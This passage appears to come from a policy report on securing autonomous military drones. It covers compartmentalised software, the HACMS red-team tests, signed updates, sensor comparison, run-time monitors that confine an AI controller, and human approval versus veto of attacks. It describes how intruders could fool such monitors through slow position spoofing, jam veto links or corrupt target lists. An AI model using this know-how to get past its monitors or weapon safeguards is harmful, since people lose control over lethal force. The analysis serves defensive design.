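In a DARPA demonstration, attackers broke into a quadcopter's video camera, overwrote the encryption keys for the control link and flew the quadcopter to their own base, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. The camera software did not need to change those keys, but the quadcopter's design allowed it to.

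A safer design gives each job a separate compartment with its own memory and permits only certain messages between compartments. In the armed aircraft, the AI compartment could report a possible radar vehicle and its coordinates and request an attack, but it could not write the authorisation for one. The navigation compartment would check whether the aircraft may fly there. A third compartment would control the weapon and release it only with a valid authorisation, inside the permitted area and before a set time.

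An intruder who controlled the AI in this design could not replace the keys or disable the abort command, but could still label a friendly truck as a radar, because that message has the right format and comes through the right channel. If the authorisation covers any radar in the area, the aircraft attacks the truck. Separation therefore protects more when a person has authorised an attack on one object rather than on a type of object.

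The simplest way to separate the compartments is to put them on different computers with few connections, but this adds weight and uses power. Several compartments can also share one processor if its operating system keeps them apart, though the separation then depends on that operating system. CHERI, a research project led from Cambridge and the American institute SRI International, enforces part of this separation in the processor. Each reference to memory carries limits on what it can reach, so engineers can divide software into many small compartments, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022).

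### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA tested separation on a full-sized aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Its mission computer communicates with the ground station and runs the camera, while a flight computer flies the aircraft. Boeing's engineers were confident that the helicopter was immune to cyber-attack, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that a red team hired by DARPA broke into it within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in other companies' components. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* dates the break-in to 2013 and says the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

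The new version used seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. It has about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers wrote a mathematical description of what the kernel should do and proved that the code never does anything else. A computer checked the proof. They also proved that, in a suitably configured system, no program can:

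- gain more authority than the access policy gives it
- change data that the policy does not let it change
- learn information from another program without permission.

The mission computer's original software had 87,000 lines, which made proving all of it correct impractical, so Boeing's engineers rebuilt it in stages. They first ran the old software unchanged inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, but it let them split the software into compartments with narrow channels between them. They then rewrote the communications, cryptography and mission management in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws. The helicopter was flying with seL4 on its mission computer by July 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

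The red team spent six weeks trying to break in and failed, even though it had the design documents, the source code and the results of the engineers' analysis. The defenders then gave the team full administrator access to the camera compartment, to simulate a breach of the weakest part, but it could not break out of that compartment.

In February 2017 the red team attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard. In one attack, a maintenance device plugged into the USB socket carried a virus meant to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. Malware reached the computers at Creech by a similar route. In another attack, the red team used camera software, supposedly corrupted by a supplier, to try to divert the helicopter into forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

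HACMS also offered some protection for the operator's override. According to Fisher in *Formal Methods at Scale*, the researchers proved that the vehicle would act on any authenticated message it received. An intruder confined to the camera compartment could not make the vehicle ignore a genuine abort command, provided the command arrived.

DARPA (2025) wrote that nobody had yet hacked the system, but it was describing its own programme, and probably few outsiders have had the chance to try. The red team's failure is better evidence, because the team knew how everything worked and started from inside the system. An enemy would rarely have both advantages, though it might have years to try, whereas the red team had weeks.

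### What the proof did not cover

The flight computer ran a commercial operating system that had not been formally verified. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software was also mostly unverified. The seL4 proofs did not cover timing channels, in which one program leaks information to another through the time its actions take. The argument that the separate proofs together made the whole helicopter secure remained informal.

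The team also left out some attacks. It assumed that enemies could always jam the radio and that an authorised user may give any command, even one that destroys the aircraft. A person who stole that user's identity could therefore do the same, and Cofer and colleagues saw no straightforward way to prevent this. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds that HACMS did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a failure.

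For an autonomous weapon, the main gap is the data that an untrusted compartment is allowed to send. The red team in the camera compartment could still send false data to the mission manager, which checked it before use. Little Bird's camera can lock on to a spot on the ground, calculate its coordinates and make the helicopter circle over it, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). The mission manager could reject coordinates in forbidden airspace, but it could not check whether the object there was a radar or a truck. None of the published attacks involved an AI model that chose targets.

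### Cheaper proofs

The air-vehicle part of HACMS cost US$18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld. Security Affairs' *seL4, Hack-proof DARPA-derived micro kernel goes open source tomorrow* estimates the cost of the whole programme at $60 million. Spread over 50,000 drones, the size of Ukraine's Shrike order, $18 million comes to $360 each, more than a Molniya originally cost. A second project would cost less, because much of the money paid for research and tools that others can now use for free. Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 with its own mission software, under a later DARPA programme called PROVERS.

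AI is now greatly reducing the effort needed to write proofs. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that the AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says that such work has historically taken years of expert effort, including 20 person-years for seL4. Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. They ran to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 for each entry point.

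In a separate project, an AI tool verified the protocol behind the Signal messaging app in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar job had taken three specialists five months, according to Inc. Russia.

The library proofs establish less than the proof of seL4 did. They rule out certain crashes but not wrong answers. They also cover only programs running on one type of processor in a simulated version of Linux, and only programs that do one thing at a time, while a drone's computer does many things at once.

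Drone makers could benefit first from proofs for the software that reads outside data, such as images and radio messages. DARPA blames faults in such software for a significant share of successful attacks, and Claude found bugs in an image decoder, among other libraries. A proof for the program that reads messages from other drones would also close one route by which malicious code could spread through a swarm.

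Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must still define what the software should do before AI can prove that it does so. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on HACMS, warn that letting AI write the definition too could create a false sense of security. The problem is worse for target recognition, because nobody knows how to write a complete mathematical definition of what a radar vehicle looks like.

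Attackers also have better tools. In an Anthropic test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rediscovered one of 21 known bugs from source code alone, while the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). An enemy with stolen source code, such as the code Ukraine says it obtained from Gaskar, can now search it for flaws faster. Easier proofs will help drone makers only if they use them before an enemy searches their code.

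### Signed software and secure start-up

A digital signature is a number that the owner calculates from a file using a secret key. The vehicle checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures, so an enemy who captures a vehicle still cannot sign anything. In a secure start-up, a small program in permanent memory checks the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the AI model and mission files.

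If intruders had replaced the firmware on Russia's "1001" servers, signatures could have exposed the change, provided the signing key was kept elsewhere. Signatures would not help if an intruder altered the software before the developers signed it or poisoned a model's training data, because the vehicle would accept the corrupted version as genuine.

The key for mission files is harder to protect than the key for software, because crews need it before every flight. An army can limit the damage by giving the planning computer a key that the vehicle accepts for routes and target lists but not for programs. A compromised planning computer could still sign a false boundary. A second officer with a separate key could check the boundary, but a crew at the front may not have time for this.

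The vehicle should also reject old software, since an earlier version may have a known flaw but still have a valid signature. But if the newest version is faulty, the crew cannot simply go back to the previous one.

The checking program can itself have flaws. Anthropic's researchers found one in Caliptra, a design for the part of a chip that checks software at start-up. The flaw could have allowed the chip to run unverified firmware, but the developers fixed it before Anthropic published the finding. Fixing such a flaw in thousands of drones could be difficult, especially if the faulty code is in read-only memory.

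### Replacing the cryptography

Signatures and encrypted commands also work only if attackers cannot break the mathematics behind them. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased AI models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports that the US National Security Agency called on owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to speed up their move to newer cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for that newer cryptography and pose no immediate threat to the public.

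This does not mean anyone can now forge commands to military drones. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given drone uses an affected algorithm, and a weakness in encryption need not be a weakness in signatures. But if a drone does use an affected signature algorithm, someone who learned to exploit the weakness might sign a false update, and secure start-up would accept it. Formal verification would not prevent this either, because HACMS assumed strong cryptography and a proof does not cover cases where its assumptions are false.

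An enemy can record an encrypted video today and decrypt it years later, but a forged command passes authentication only while the vehicle still accepts the old algorithm. Owners who replace the algorithm in time therefore protect all later commands. They should replace it while they still trust the old signatures, because the vehicle will use an old signature to check the update that installs the new algorithm. A weapon with the old one in permanent memory may need new hardware, and weapons can spend years in storage.

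The new signatures are also longer. The shortest signature under ML-DSA, one of the American standards, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type. Over a slow radio link of 9,600 bits a second, the ML-DSA signature takes about two seconds to send, instead of a twentieth of a second. That delay is acceptable for an update but not for an urgent stop command. One solution is to use the long signature when the vehicle and its operator first connect, then protect each command with a short code based on a secret they share.

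### Erasing keys and models on capture

Enemies sometimes want to capture a vehicle more to get its contents than to use it. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Moscow think tank offered a reward to anyone who captured a THeMIS, an Estonian-made ground vehicle that Ukraine uses, and delivered it to the Russian armed forces. The paper also notes that anti-tamper measures work less well on unmanned vehicles than on equipment in guarded buildings.

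Erasing a four-gigabyte AI model by overwriting it at 200 megabytes a second takes 20 seconds, and the computer may not keep running that long after the vehicle crashes. The designer can instead encrypt the stored model and erase only the key, which may be 32 bytes long. If the key is in memory that loses its contents without power, destroying the battery also erases the key. The model is still readable while it is running, so a captor who reaches a working computer quickly may be able to copy it.

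The vehicle has to recognise capture from signs such as a tripped switch under the cover, a long period without contact or an unexpected landing. If the trigger is sensitive, a mechanic opening the cover can set it off, and so can a jammer, just as jamming can provoke self-destruction. A less sensitive trigger may not go off after a real capture, as perhaps happened with the RQ-170.

Erasure can also destroy evidence. If an autonomous boat fires on another navy's ship and then erases itself, its owner loses the logs that might have shown an intrusion. The boat could instead keep its logs but encrypt each entry with a public key whose private key stays at base, so that neither the boat nor a captor could read them. Giving each vehicle its own keys also limits the damage if a captor defeats the erasure on one of them.

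### Comparing independent sensors

The helicopter at White Sands was vulnerable partly because its software combined sensor readings instead of comparing them. A simple comparison uses the aircraft's motion sensors to calculate how far it has travelled and raises an alarm if the satellite position differs by too much. This would catch a sudden false jump of a kilometre.

A patient attacker can stay below the alarm threshold. Motion sensors build up errors over time, so the software has to tolerate a growing difference. If it allows one metre per second of flight, an attacker who shifts the false position by 0.9 metres a second would move the aircraft 540 metres off course in ten minutes without an alarm. A camera that recognises landmarks could expose this, because its errors do not keep growing in the same way, but it adds weight and may be useless in fog or over open water.

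When two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. A third sensor can identify the faulty one if it fails for different reasons. Three cameras that feed the same AI model offer little protection against a printed pattern or a hidden trigger, because the same flawed software processes all three pictures. The designer also has to decide what the aircraft does after an alarm. If it turns back, an attacker who cannot steer it can still end its mission by making its sensors disagree.

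### A monitor that enforces a boundary

Run-time assurance adds a simple, trusted monitor that switches control from a complex controller to a simple backup when the vehicle is about to break a set limit. Because safety depends on the monitor and the backup, the complex controller can be an AI program that nobody fully understands.

Suppose the armed aircraft must stay inside a marked area. The AI controller chooses where to fly. Several times a second, the monitor calculates whether the aircraft could still turn in time if it continued straight towards the boundary. If there is only just enough room, the monitor disconnects the AI, and the backup controller turns the aircraft back. In still air, the distance it needs is roughly:

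margin = v × t + v² / (g × tan φ) + e

Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the turn begins, g is gravitational acceleration, φ is the aircraft's bank angle, and e is its possible position error. At 100 kilometres an hour (27.8 metres a second), with a one-second delay, a bank of 45 degrees and an error of 15 metres, the margin is about 28 + 79 + 15 = 122 metres. At 200 kilometres an hour it is about 385 metres. Wind blowing towards the boundary increases the margin.

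The main drawback is that the monitor reduces the area the AI can use. If it kept the slower aircraft 122 metres from every edge of a search area one kilometre square, the AI could use only about 57% of the area. A monitor that takes the aircraft's direction into account would leave more usable area, but it would be more complicated and therefore harder to verify.

An intruder who controls the AI cannot fly the aircraft out of the area if the monitor is in a separate compartment and has a correct boundary file and the aircraft's true position. The slow deception described above gives the monitor a false position, so it would register the aircraft as inside the area when it was up to 540 metres outside. Run-time assurance therefore depends on signed files, sensor comparison and a backup controller that works under attack.

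### Why lawful targets are harder

A boundary suits a monitor because engineers can write it as a short calculation from inputs the aircraft can measure, and can test whether the answer is right. Deciding whether a target is lawful may require knowing what the object is, what it is being used for, whether soldiers are surrendering and how many civilians are nearby. The aircraft's sensors cannot detect some of these things, and some require judgement.

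To answer these questions, a monitor would need its own target-recognition model and information about the battle. It would then be about as complex as the controller it checks, and could be fooled in the same ways. The lack of clear requirements is already a significant obstacle to verifying autonomous systems, according to *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of research workshops.

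Designers can enforce simpler limits that make unlawful attacks less likely. A monitor can block attacks near a hospital marked on its map, after a time limit, or beyond a set number of shots. These limits reduce the damage potential that Scharre describes, since they restrict how far, how long and how often a corrupted weapon can attack. They would protect a friendly truck outside the permitted area, but one inside it would depend on a person recognising it and refusing to approve the attack.

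### Different software across a fleet

An army can also divide its fleet between two versions of the software. In the earlier example, a flaw shared by 100 drones gave an intruder a 1% chance of taking them all. Suppose instead that 50 drones run each version, and each version has an independent 1% chance of containing such a flaw. The chance of losing at least 50 drones rises to almost 2%, but the chance of losing all 100 falls to 0.01%. The average loss is still one drone. A second version is therefore worth paying for mainly when losing the whole fleet once would be much worse than losing half of it twice.

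The two versions will rarely be fully independent. They may share an open-source library, training images or a supplier, and programmers working separately can misunderstand the same difficult requirement. They may also run on the same processor. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a security flaw in a processor architecture would be present in every chip built to that architecture and would probably be impossible to fix after deployment.

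Two versions also need two sets of tests, updates and trained technicians. It is cheaper to have the build tools arrange each copy of a program differently in memory, so that an attack written for one copy may crash another instead of taking it over. This does not protect against a poisoned model or a false target list, which works the same way in every copy. For most fleets, it probably makes sense to share a small, verified kernel and pay for multiple versions of the AI models and other large programs that nobody can verify.

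### An onboard defender

A vehicle out of contact cannot call a security team when it detects an attack. Madsen and colleagues, at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the University of Oslo, tried to give such a vehicle its own software defender using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties for the actions it tries.

The vehicle, a THeMIS, had to reach a certain point in time. In the scenario, an attacker had got into the vehicle through a supplier. In the simpler of two experiments, the simulated attacker switched the brake, the generator or the high-voltage system on or off, which could stop the vehicle. The defender could switch a component on or off, or do nothing. It earned two points for each step in which the vehicle drove and the defender left it alone, and lost ten for interfering with a vehicle that was already driving. Reaching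 the goal earned 50 points.

Training took 26 seconds with a simple method and 23 minutes with one that used a neural network. In simulation, the simple method did better than random choices. The researchers then moved the trained defenders to a real THeMIS, which drove, stopped and started again as attacks and responses followed one another. The test showed that software trained in a very simple simulation could operate a real military vehicle.

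The study gives little evidence of how well such a defender would protect a mission. The researchers did not measure how often it succeeded on the real vehicle. In simulation, the goal was 800 steps away and the limit was 1,800, but the trained defenders averaged about 1,590 to 1,760 steps, depending on the method and experiment. Each average comes from only three runs, and the highest are close enough to the limit that some runs may have failed. The researchers compared the simple method with random choices but not with a short list of rules, such as "if the brake is on, turn it off", which might have done just as well.

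The researchers also assumed that something else had already detected the attacks, so the defender did not have to. On a real mission, detection may be the harder part. They give the example of a blinking light that might be secretly transmitting data. Shutting down the computer that controls the light would stop the leak, but might also disable other parts of the vehicle and cause a crash. An intruder who knew the defender would respond this way could make the light blink on purpose.

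## How can people keep control of the use of force?

A run-time monitor can keep the small armed aircraft from the earlier example inside its search area, but it can't distinguish an enemy radar from a friendly truck. A person has to judge which one the vehicle ahead is, and the designer has to decide when. The person could make that judgment before launch, before each attack, or during the operation, by vetoing an attack the weapon is about to make.

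*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes "control-by-design", which people build in before an engagement, from "finger on the button" control, which lets them stop an engagement in progress. A weapon can combine both. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) treats control as something several people exercise over a long period, some of them well before the mission.

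Scharre recounts a case from the Kosovo war in which a crew corrected a targeting mistake after launch. On 17 April 1999 an American F-15E crew launched a remotely steered weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected a Serbian radar. The picture from the weapon cleared 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered it into an empty field. The video later showed a church and nothing identifiable as a radar. The crew could correct the mistake only because they had a working link to the weapon and an accurate picture from it.

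### What silence means

| When a person decides | If the link is cut | If the display is false | If the approval channel is compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The weapon carries on within its limits | An officer may approve the wrong area or target list, but has time to check it | An intruder can load false limits, perhaps onto many vehicles |
| Before each attack | The weapon does not attack | The operator may approve the wrong target | A forged approval can release the weapon |
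| By veto | The attack stops or goes ahead, depending on the design | Nothing looks wrong, so nobody objects | An intruder can discard the veto |

The main security difference between requiring human approval and relying on a human veto is what the weapon does when it receives no message. A weapon that requires approval doesn't attack, so an intruder who wants an attack has to forge a message. If the weapon attacks unless someone objects, an intruder who has already corrupted the target list only has to jam the link that would carry the veto.

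A designer can narrow this gap by starting the veto period only after the control station confirms that it received the warning. Jamming would then prevent the attack. But the weapon would depend on the link almost as much as one that needs approval, and the confirmation would not show that anyone had read the warning.

Scharre sorts armed vehicles by what they may attack after losing contact. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets it finds. Self-defence relies on the vehicle to recognise a threat, so an intruder who made friendly soldiers look like attackers could cause it to use force against them.

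### Locking the weapon until someone approves

With live approval, the weapon stays locked until it receives a message signed with the operator's key. The message should specify one target and its position and expire after a short time. It should also repeat a random number that the aircraft has just generated, so that an intruder cannot record a genuine approval and send it again later.

These precautions protect the message, but the operator may still be relying on false information. SIPRI (2025) points out that a false identification by an advisory system causes harm only if people act on it, but an intruder can try to make them do so. For example, corrupted software could send the operator an old image of a real radar with the coordinates of a friendly truck. The operator would see a radar and sign the truck's coordinates.

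*Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* recommends that displays show how uncertain and how recent their information is. That might expose the old image, unless the intruder has also changed the image's time stamp. Checking the coordinates against a separate, up-to-date record of friendly positions would reveal the swap regardless of what the picture showed.

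An army can also require two people to approve each attack, each with a separate key and radio channel. An intruder who steals one key or takes over one control station then cannot release the weapon. The second person may also catch a mistake, though perhaps less often than hoped. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which a computer aid recommended moving left or right. Participants followed the aid 75.3% of the time when it was correct and 56.6% when it was wrong. If two operators behaved like this and judged independently, both would accept a wrong recommendation 32% of the time (0.566²). Both would accept a correct one only 57% of the time, so requiring two approvals would also block many attacks that the aid had correctly recommended.

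Real operators would rarely judge independently. Two people watching the same video can fall for the same deception, and someone who knows a senior officer has already approved may hardly judge at all. The second person needs a separate source of information, such as a different drone's camera. Both communication links also have to work. If each is available 80% of the time, independently of the other, both are available only 64% of the time.

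### Limits set before launch

An operator who can't count on a link can set limits in advance on area, time, target type and number of attacks. Systems now in development let operators define the set of targets and the "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack, according to Perry World House. After an intrusion, some of these limits are much more dependable than others:

- A limit on target type is only as good as the AI model that applies it.
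- A limit on area depends on the aircraft knowing its position, so spoofing can weaken it.
- A limit on time depends on a clock. Counterfeit satellite signals can carry a false time, so a timer that counts from launch is safer.
- A limit on the number of attacks needs only a counter, and a drone with one warhead cannot exceed one attack whatever its software does.

CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), by former US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, describes how American weapons have combined such limits. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine fielded in 1979, released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, and friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were and stayed away. If an enemy had corrupted the mine's library of submarine sounds, staying away would still have protected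 friendly submarines, because it did not depend on the mine.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small weapon that could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in larger areas or on longer missions. A data link would have let an operator supervise the weapon, but it would have raised the weapon's cost and given an enemy something else to attack. Designers of cheap attack drones now face much the same choice about whether to include a data link.

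Authority to attack should also expire, because the information behind it goes out of date. If a vehicle can move at speed v, then after time t it could be anywhere within an area of:

A = π(vt)²

Each extra minute that a weapon is authorised to attack gives it more ground to search and more chances to meet something that looks like its target. A radar vehicle that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 3 square kilometres after two minutes, and within about 79 square kilometres after ten. If the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s found no ship at the expected position, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. A short time limit on the authority to attack also restricts an intruder who gains access late, or an enemy who captures the drone and tries to reuse it.

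### One mission under two designs

Suppose the small armed aircraft is flying at 100 kilometres an hour towards a search area one kilometre square. Its link fails three minutes before it arrives, when it is five kilometres away.

In the first design, the aircraft can navigate, but not attack, on its own. It flies on, searches for ten minutes and photographs anything that resembles the radar. The weapon stays locked unless the link returns and an operator approves. Otherwise, the aircraft returns with the photographs. In the second design, the limits the operator set at launch allow one attack on one type of radar vehicle, inside the square and within ten minutes of arrival. The aircraft attacks the first object that meets those limits.

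The table compares the designs using mostly invented probabilities. If the files are correct and the aircraft is free to attack, it finds and hits the radar 70% of the time. If an intruder has added friendly trucks to the target list, it finds and hits a truck 50% of the time. The link returns in time for an approval 30% of the time. The operator accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as the participants in the experiment with the computer aid.

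| | Live approval | Limits set at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the radar, if the files are correct | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.75 = 16% | 70% |
| Hits a friendly truck, if the target list is corrupted | 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.57 = 9% | 50% |
| Last chance to correct an error | When the operator sees the target | Before the link fails, unless it returns |

Live approval prevents more than four fifths of the attacks on trucks, but also more than three quarters of the successful missions. Both effects come mostly from the lack of a link to the operator, which stops good and bad attacks alike. The operator in this case adds little protection because they accept most wrong recommendations. An operator who rejected nine in ten such recommendations would reduce attacks on trucks to 1.5%, without any change to the aircraft.

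The 50% figure for preset limits depends heavily on where the square is. If the army keeps its own vehicles out of the square and the boundary is intact, the aircraft can't hit a friendly truck even with a corrupted target list. But the boundary and the target list may be in the same mission file, in which case an intruder who can change one can probably change the other.

The two designs also differ when the situation changes. Headquarters might learn, a minute after the link fails, that a friendly unit has entered the square. An aircraft that needs live approval will not attack unless someone approves the attack, but headquarters has no way to warn an aircraft operating within preset limits.

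A third design would suit this mission better if a reconnaissance drone could find the radar first. The operator could approve an attack on that particular radar vehicle while the link still worked, and the approval would expire after five minutes. The aircraft would arrive with two minutes left to search. The Shrike's lock-on guidance does something similar over a shorter distance.

### Experiments on approval and veto

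Researchers call it "management by consent" when a person must approve each action, and "management by exception" when the system acts unless a person vetoes it. In an early study, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the two by having people supervise up to four simulated drones. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that consent gave the best performance and situational awareness. However, a 2004 follow-up by Ruff and others found no difference.

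Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment with 12 participants, including students and military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy a list of targets. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time. Each participant used one of four levels of software support, with three participants per level. At the highest level, the software armed and fired the weapons itself, after giving the participant up to 30 seconds to veto each action. At the other three levels, participants armed and fired the weapons themselves, with the help of a table, a timeline, or a timeline with advice about busy periods.

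In an experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, text messages sometimes cancelled a target during the mission, and participants had to notice the message and prevent the attack. Participants destroyed cancelled targets in seven of about 36 opportunities when events were frequent, and in one of about 24 when events were rarer. Those with a veto had the best grasp of current events, yet they attacked more cancelled targets than the two groups with a timeline. The researchers suspected complacency and warned that a veto may be unsuitable for releasing weapons.

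The warning is sensible, but this experiment supports it only weakly. The difference between levels was not statistically significant. Complacency about automatic firing also cannot explain why the group with only a table did worse than the timeline groups, because that group fired every weapon by hand. The clearer result is that busy people miss cancellations, which matters whether they are approving or vetoing.

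In the experiment, the group with advice had the lowest scores when events were frequent. This also seems to contradict the 2002 result, because Cummings and Mitchell treated that group's level of automation as the closest to consent. But the advice concerned scheduling, and it led participants to request too many delays and created more work. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about asking a person to approve an attack.

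"Veto" can also mean different arrangements. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 41 participants who each worked with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers. In the veto condition, the software marked a soldier as friendly, enemy or neither, then told the participant, who could change the mark. Changing a mark afterwards is a reasonable way to correct a map, but a veto over a weapon has to come before the weapon is used.

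How many vehicles one person can supervise depends on the task. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants managed three drones fairly easily but struggled with more than six. Grouping the drones into teams helped, because participants could direct a team instead of each aircraft. With armed drones, grouping would also mean that one decision covered several weapons, including any that an intruder had corrupted.

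*Black Box Warfare* (2026; abstract in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*), a much larger study, tested people who might actually make such decisions. Its two experiments used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Unlike people showing the automation bias described earlier, they tended to distrust the AI, especially when an attack could cause heavy collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

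Distrust of the system's recommendations would help against a corrupted target list, but it would also lead people to reject some valid attacks. Explanations could help an intruder if they make false recommendations more convincing. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants who saw more of a decision aid's workings followed its wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

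Soldiers may also behave differently in a study than in a war. The study, as quoted in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, notes reports that many operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. That may be enough time to confirm that a target is a tank, but hardly enough to consider who else is nearby. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, similarly argues that someone who presses "approve" controls the weapon but may not have exercised the judgement about the circumstances that the law of war requires.

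### Links, speed and mass attack

Militaries moved decisions on board because jamming cut their links, and requiring live human approval makes them depend on those links again. In the worked mission, this requirement prevented most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. It also reports that British defence officials are considering dropping the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop".

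One way to keep control is to have a person approve attacks, which takes much less communication than flying a drone remotely. A still picture of 20 kilobytes takes about 17 seconds to send at 9,600 bits a second, and the approval is far smaller. The short-range links that Scharre expected could carry both the picture and the approval for an expensive aircraft working alongside crewed vehicles. They are less plausible for thousands of cheap drones, each of which would need a better radio and someone to answer its requests.

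ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that calls for a legal minimum of human involvement, replies that AI models are most dangerously fragile in the same conditions that make autonomy necessary. This supports caution about what the weapon may attack, but it will not persuade a commander whose alternative is a drone that cannot attack.

The objection about speed is strongest in air defence. Suppose 30 attack drones approach a base at 180 kilometres an hour and its radar detects them six kilometres away. The defenders have 120 seconds. If one operator needs six seconds to approve each shot, ten drones will arrive before the operator has considered them. If the guns could fire unless the operator vetoed a shot, they could engage all 30 at once.

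Scharre reported in 2016 that more than 30 countries had defensive weapons with a mode that lets people veto an attack. Relying on a veto is least risky for these weapons because they protect a small area and their operators are connected by cable, which a jammer can't block, and are close enough to switch the weapon off by hand. The same weapon on an uncrewed vessel has no operators aboard to do this.

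Some defences still have a person confirm each target. One is the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software automatically blocks fire around friendly aircraft, which it tracks more reliably than a person could, but the person may notice something the software was not built to recognise.

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine applies the speed argument more widely. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. At a September hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026,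 *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Speed matters much less for many attacks on the ground. A few seconds' delay can be fatal when a missile is incoming, but a parked radar will usually still be there after the delay. Scharre makes the same point about soldiers approaching on foot, who move slowly enough for a person to authorise each shot.

The CBU-105 bomb, discussed in CNAS's paper, is a harder example for supporters of live approval. It releases 40 small munitions over a group of armoured vehicles, and each finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 people. The paper argues that requiring live approval might push commanders towards unguided weapons that kill more civilians. It concludes that once a person has deliberately begun a lawful attack, the weapon should be allowed to finish it alone within set limits.

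The argument is convincing for the skeets, which cover at most about 1,500 by 500 feet. A commander can know roughly what is in that area when the bomb falls, and an intruder has only seconds and a few hundred metres to exploit. Neither is true of the LOCAAS, a drone that could search for half an hour and cover more than 2,000 times as much ground.

It also assumes that the weapon still has the limits its commander chose. The paper lists hacking and spoofing among the possible causes to investigate after an unintended attack, but by then the weapon has already struck. If an intruder can rewrite the limits, only the drone's fuel and ammunition restrict the damage it can do, and its operators may believe it is still confined to the kill box.

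An army that relies on preset limits therefore has to guard them more closely than the rest of the mission file. It could require a second officer's signature, keep the limits in a separate compartment, and have the crew read them back from the aircraft before launch. In flight, the aircraft could accept messages that tighten the limits, for example by shrinking the area or bringing the expiry time forward, but reject any that loosen them. As with a stop-only channel, a forged message could then do limited harm, and an intruder who wanted a longer or wider attack would have to change the limits before take-off.

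## What do the rules require, and how well are systems tested?

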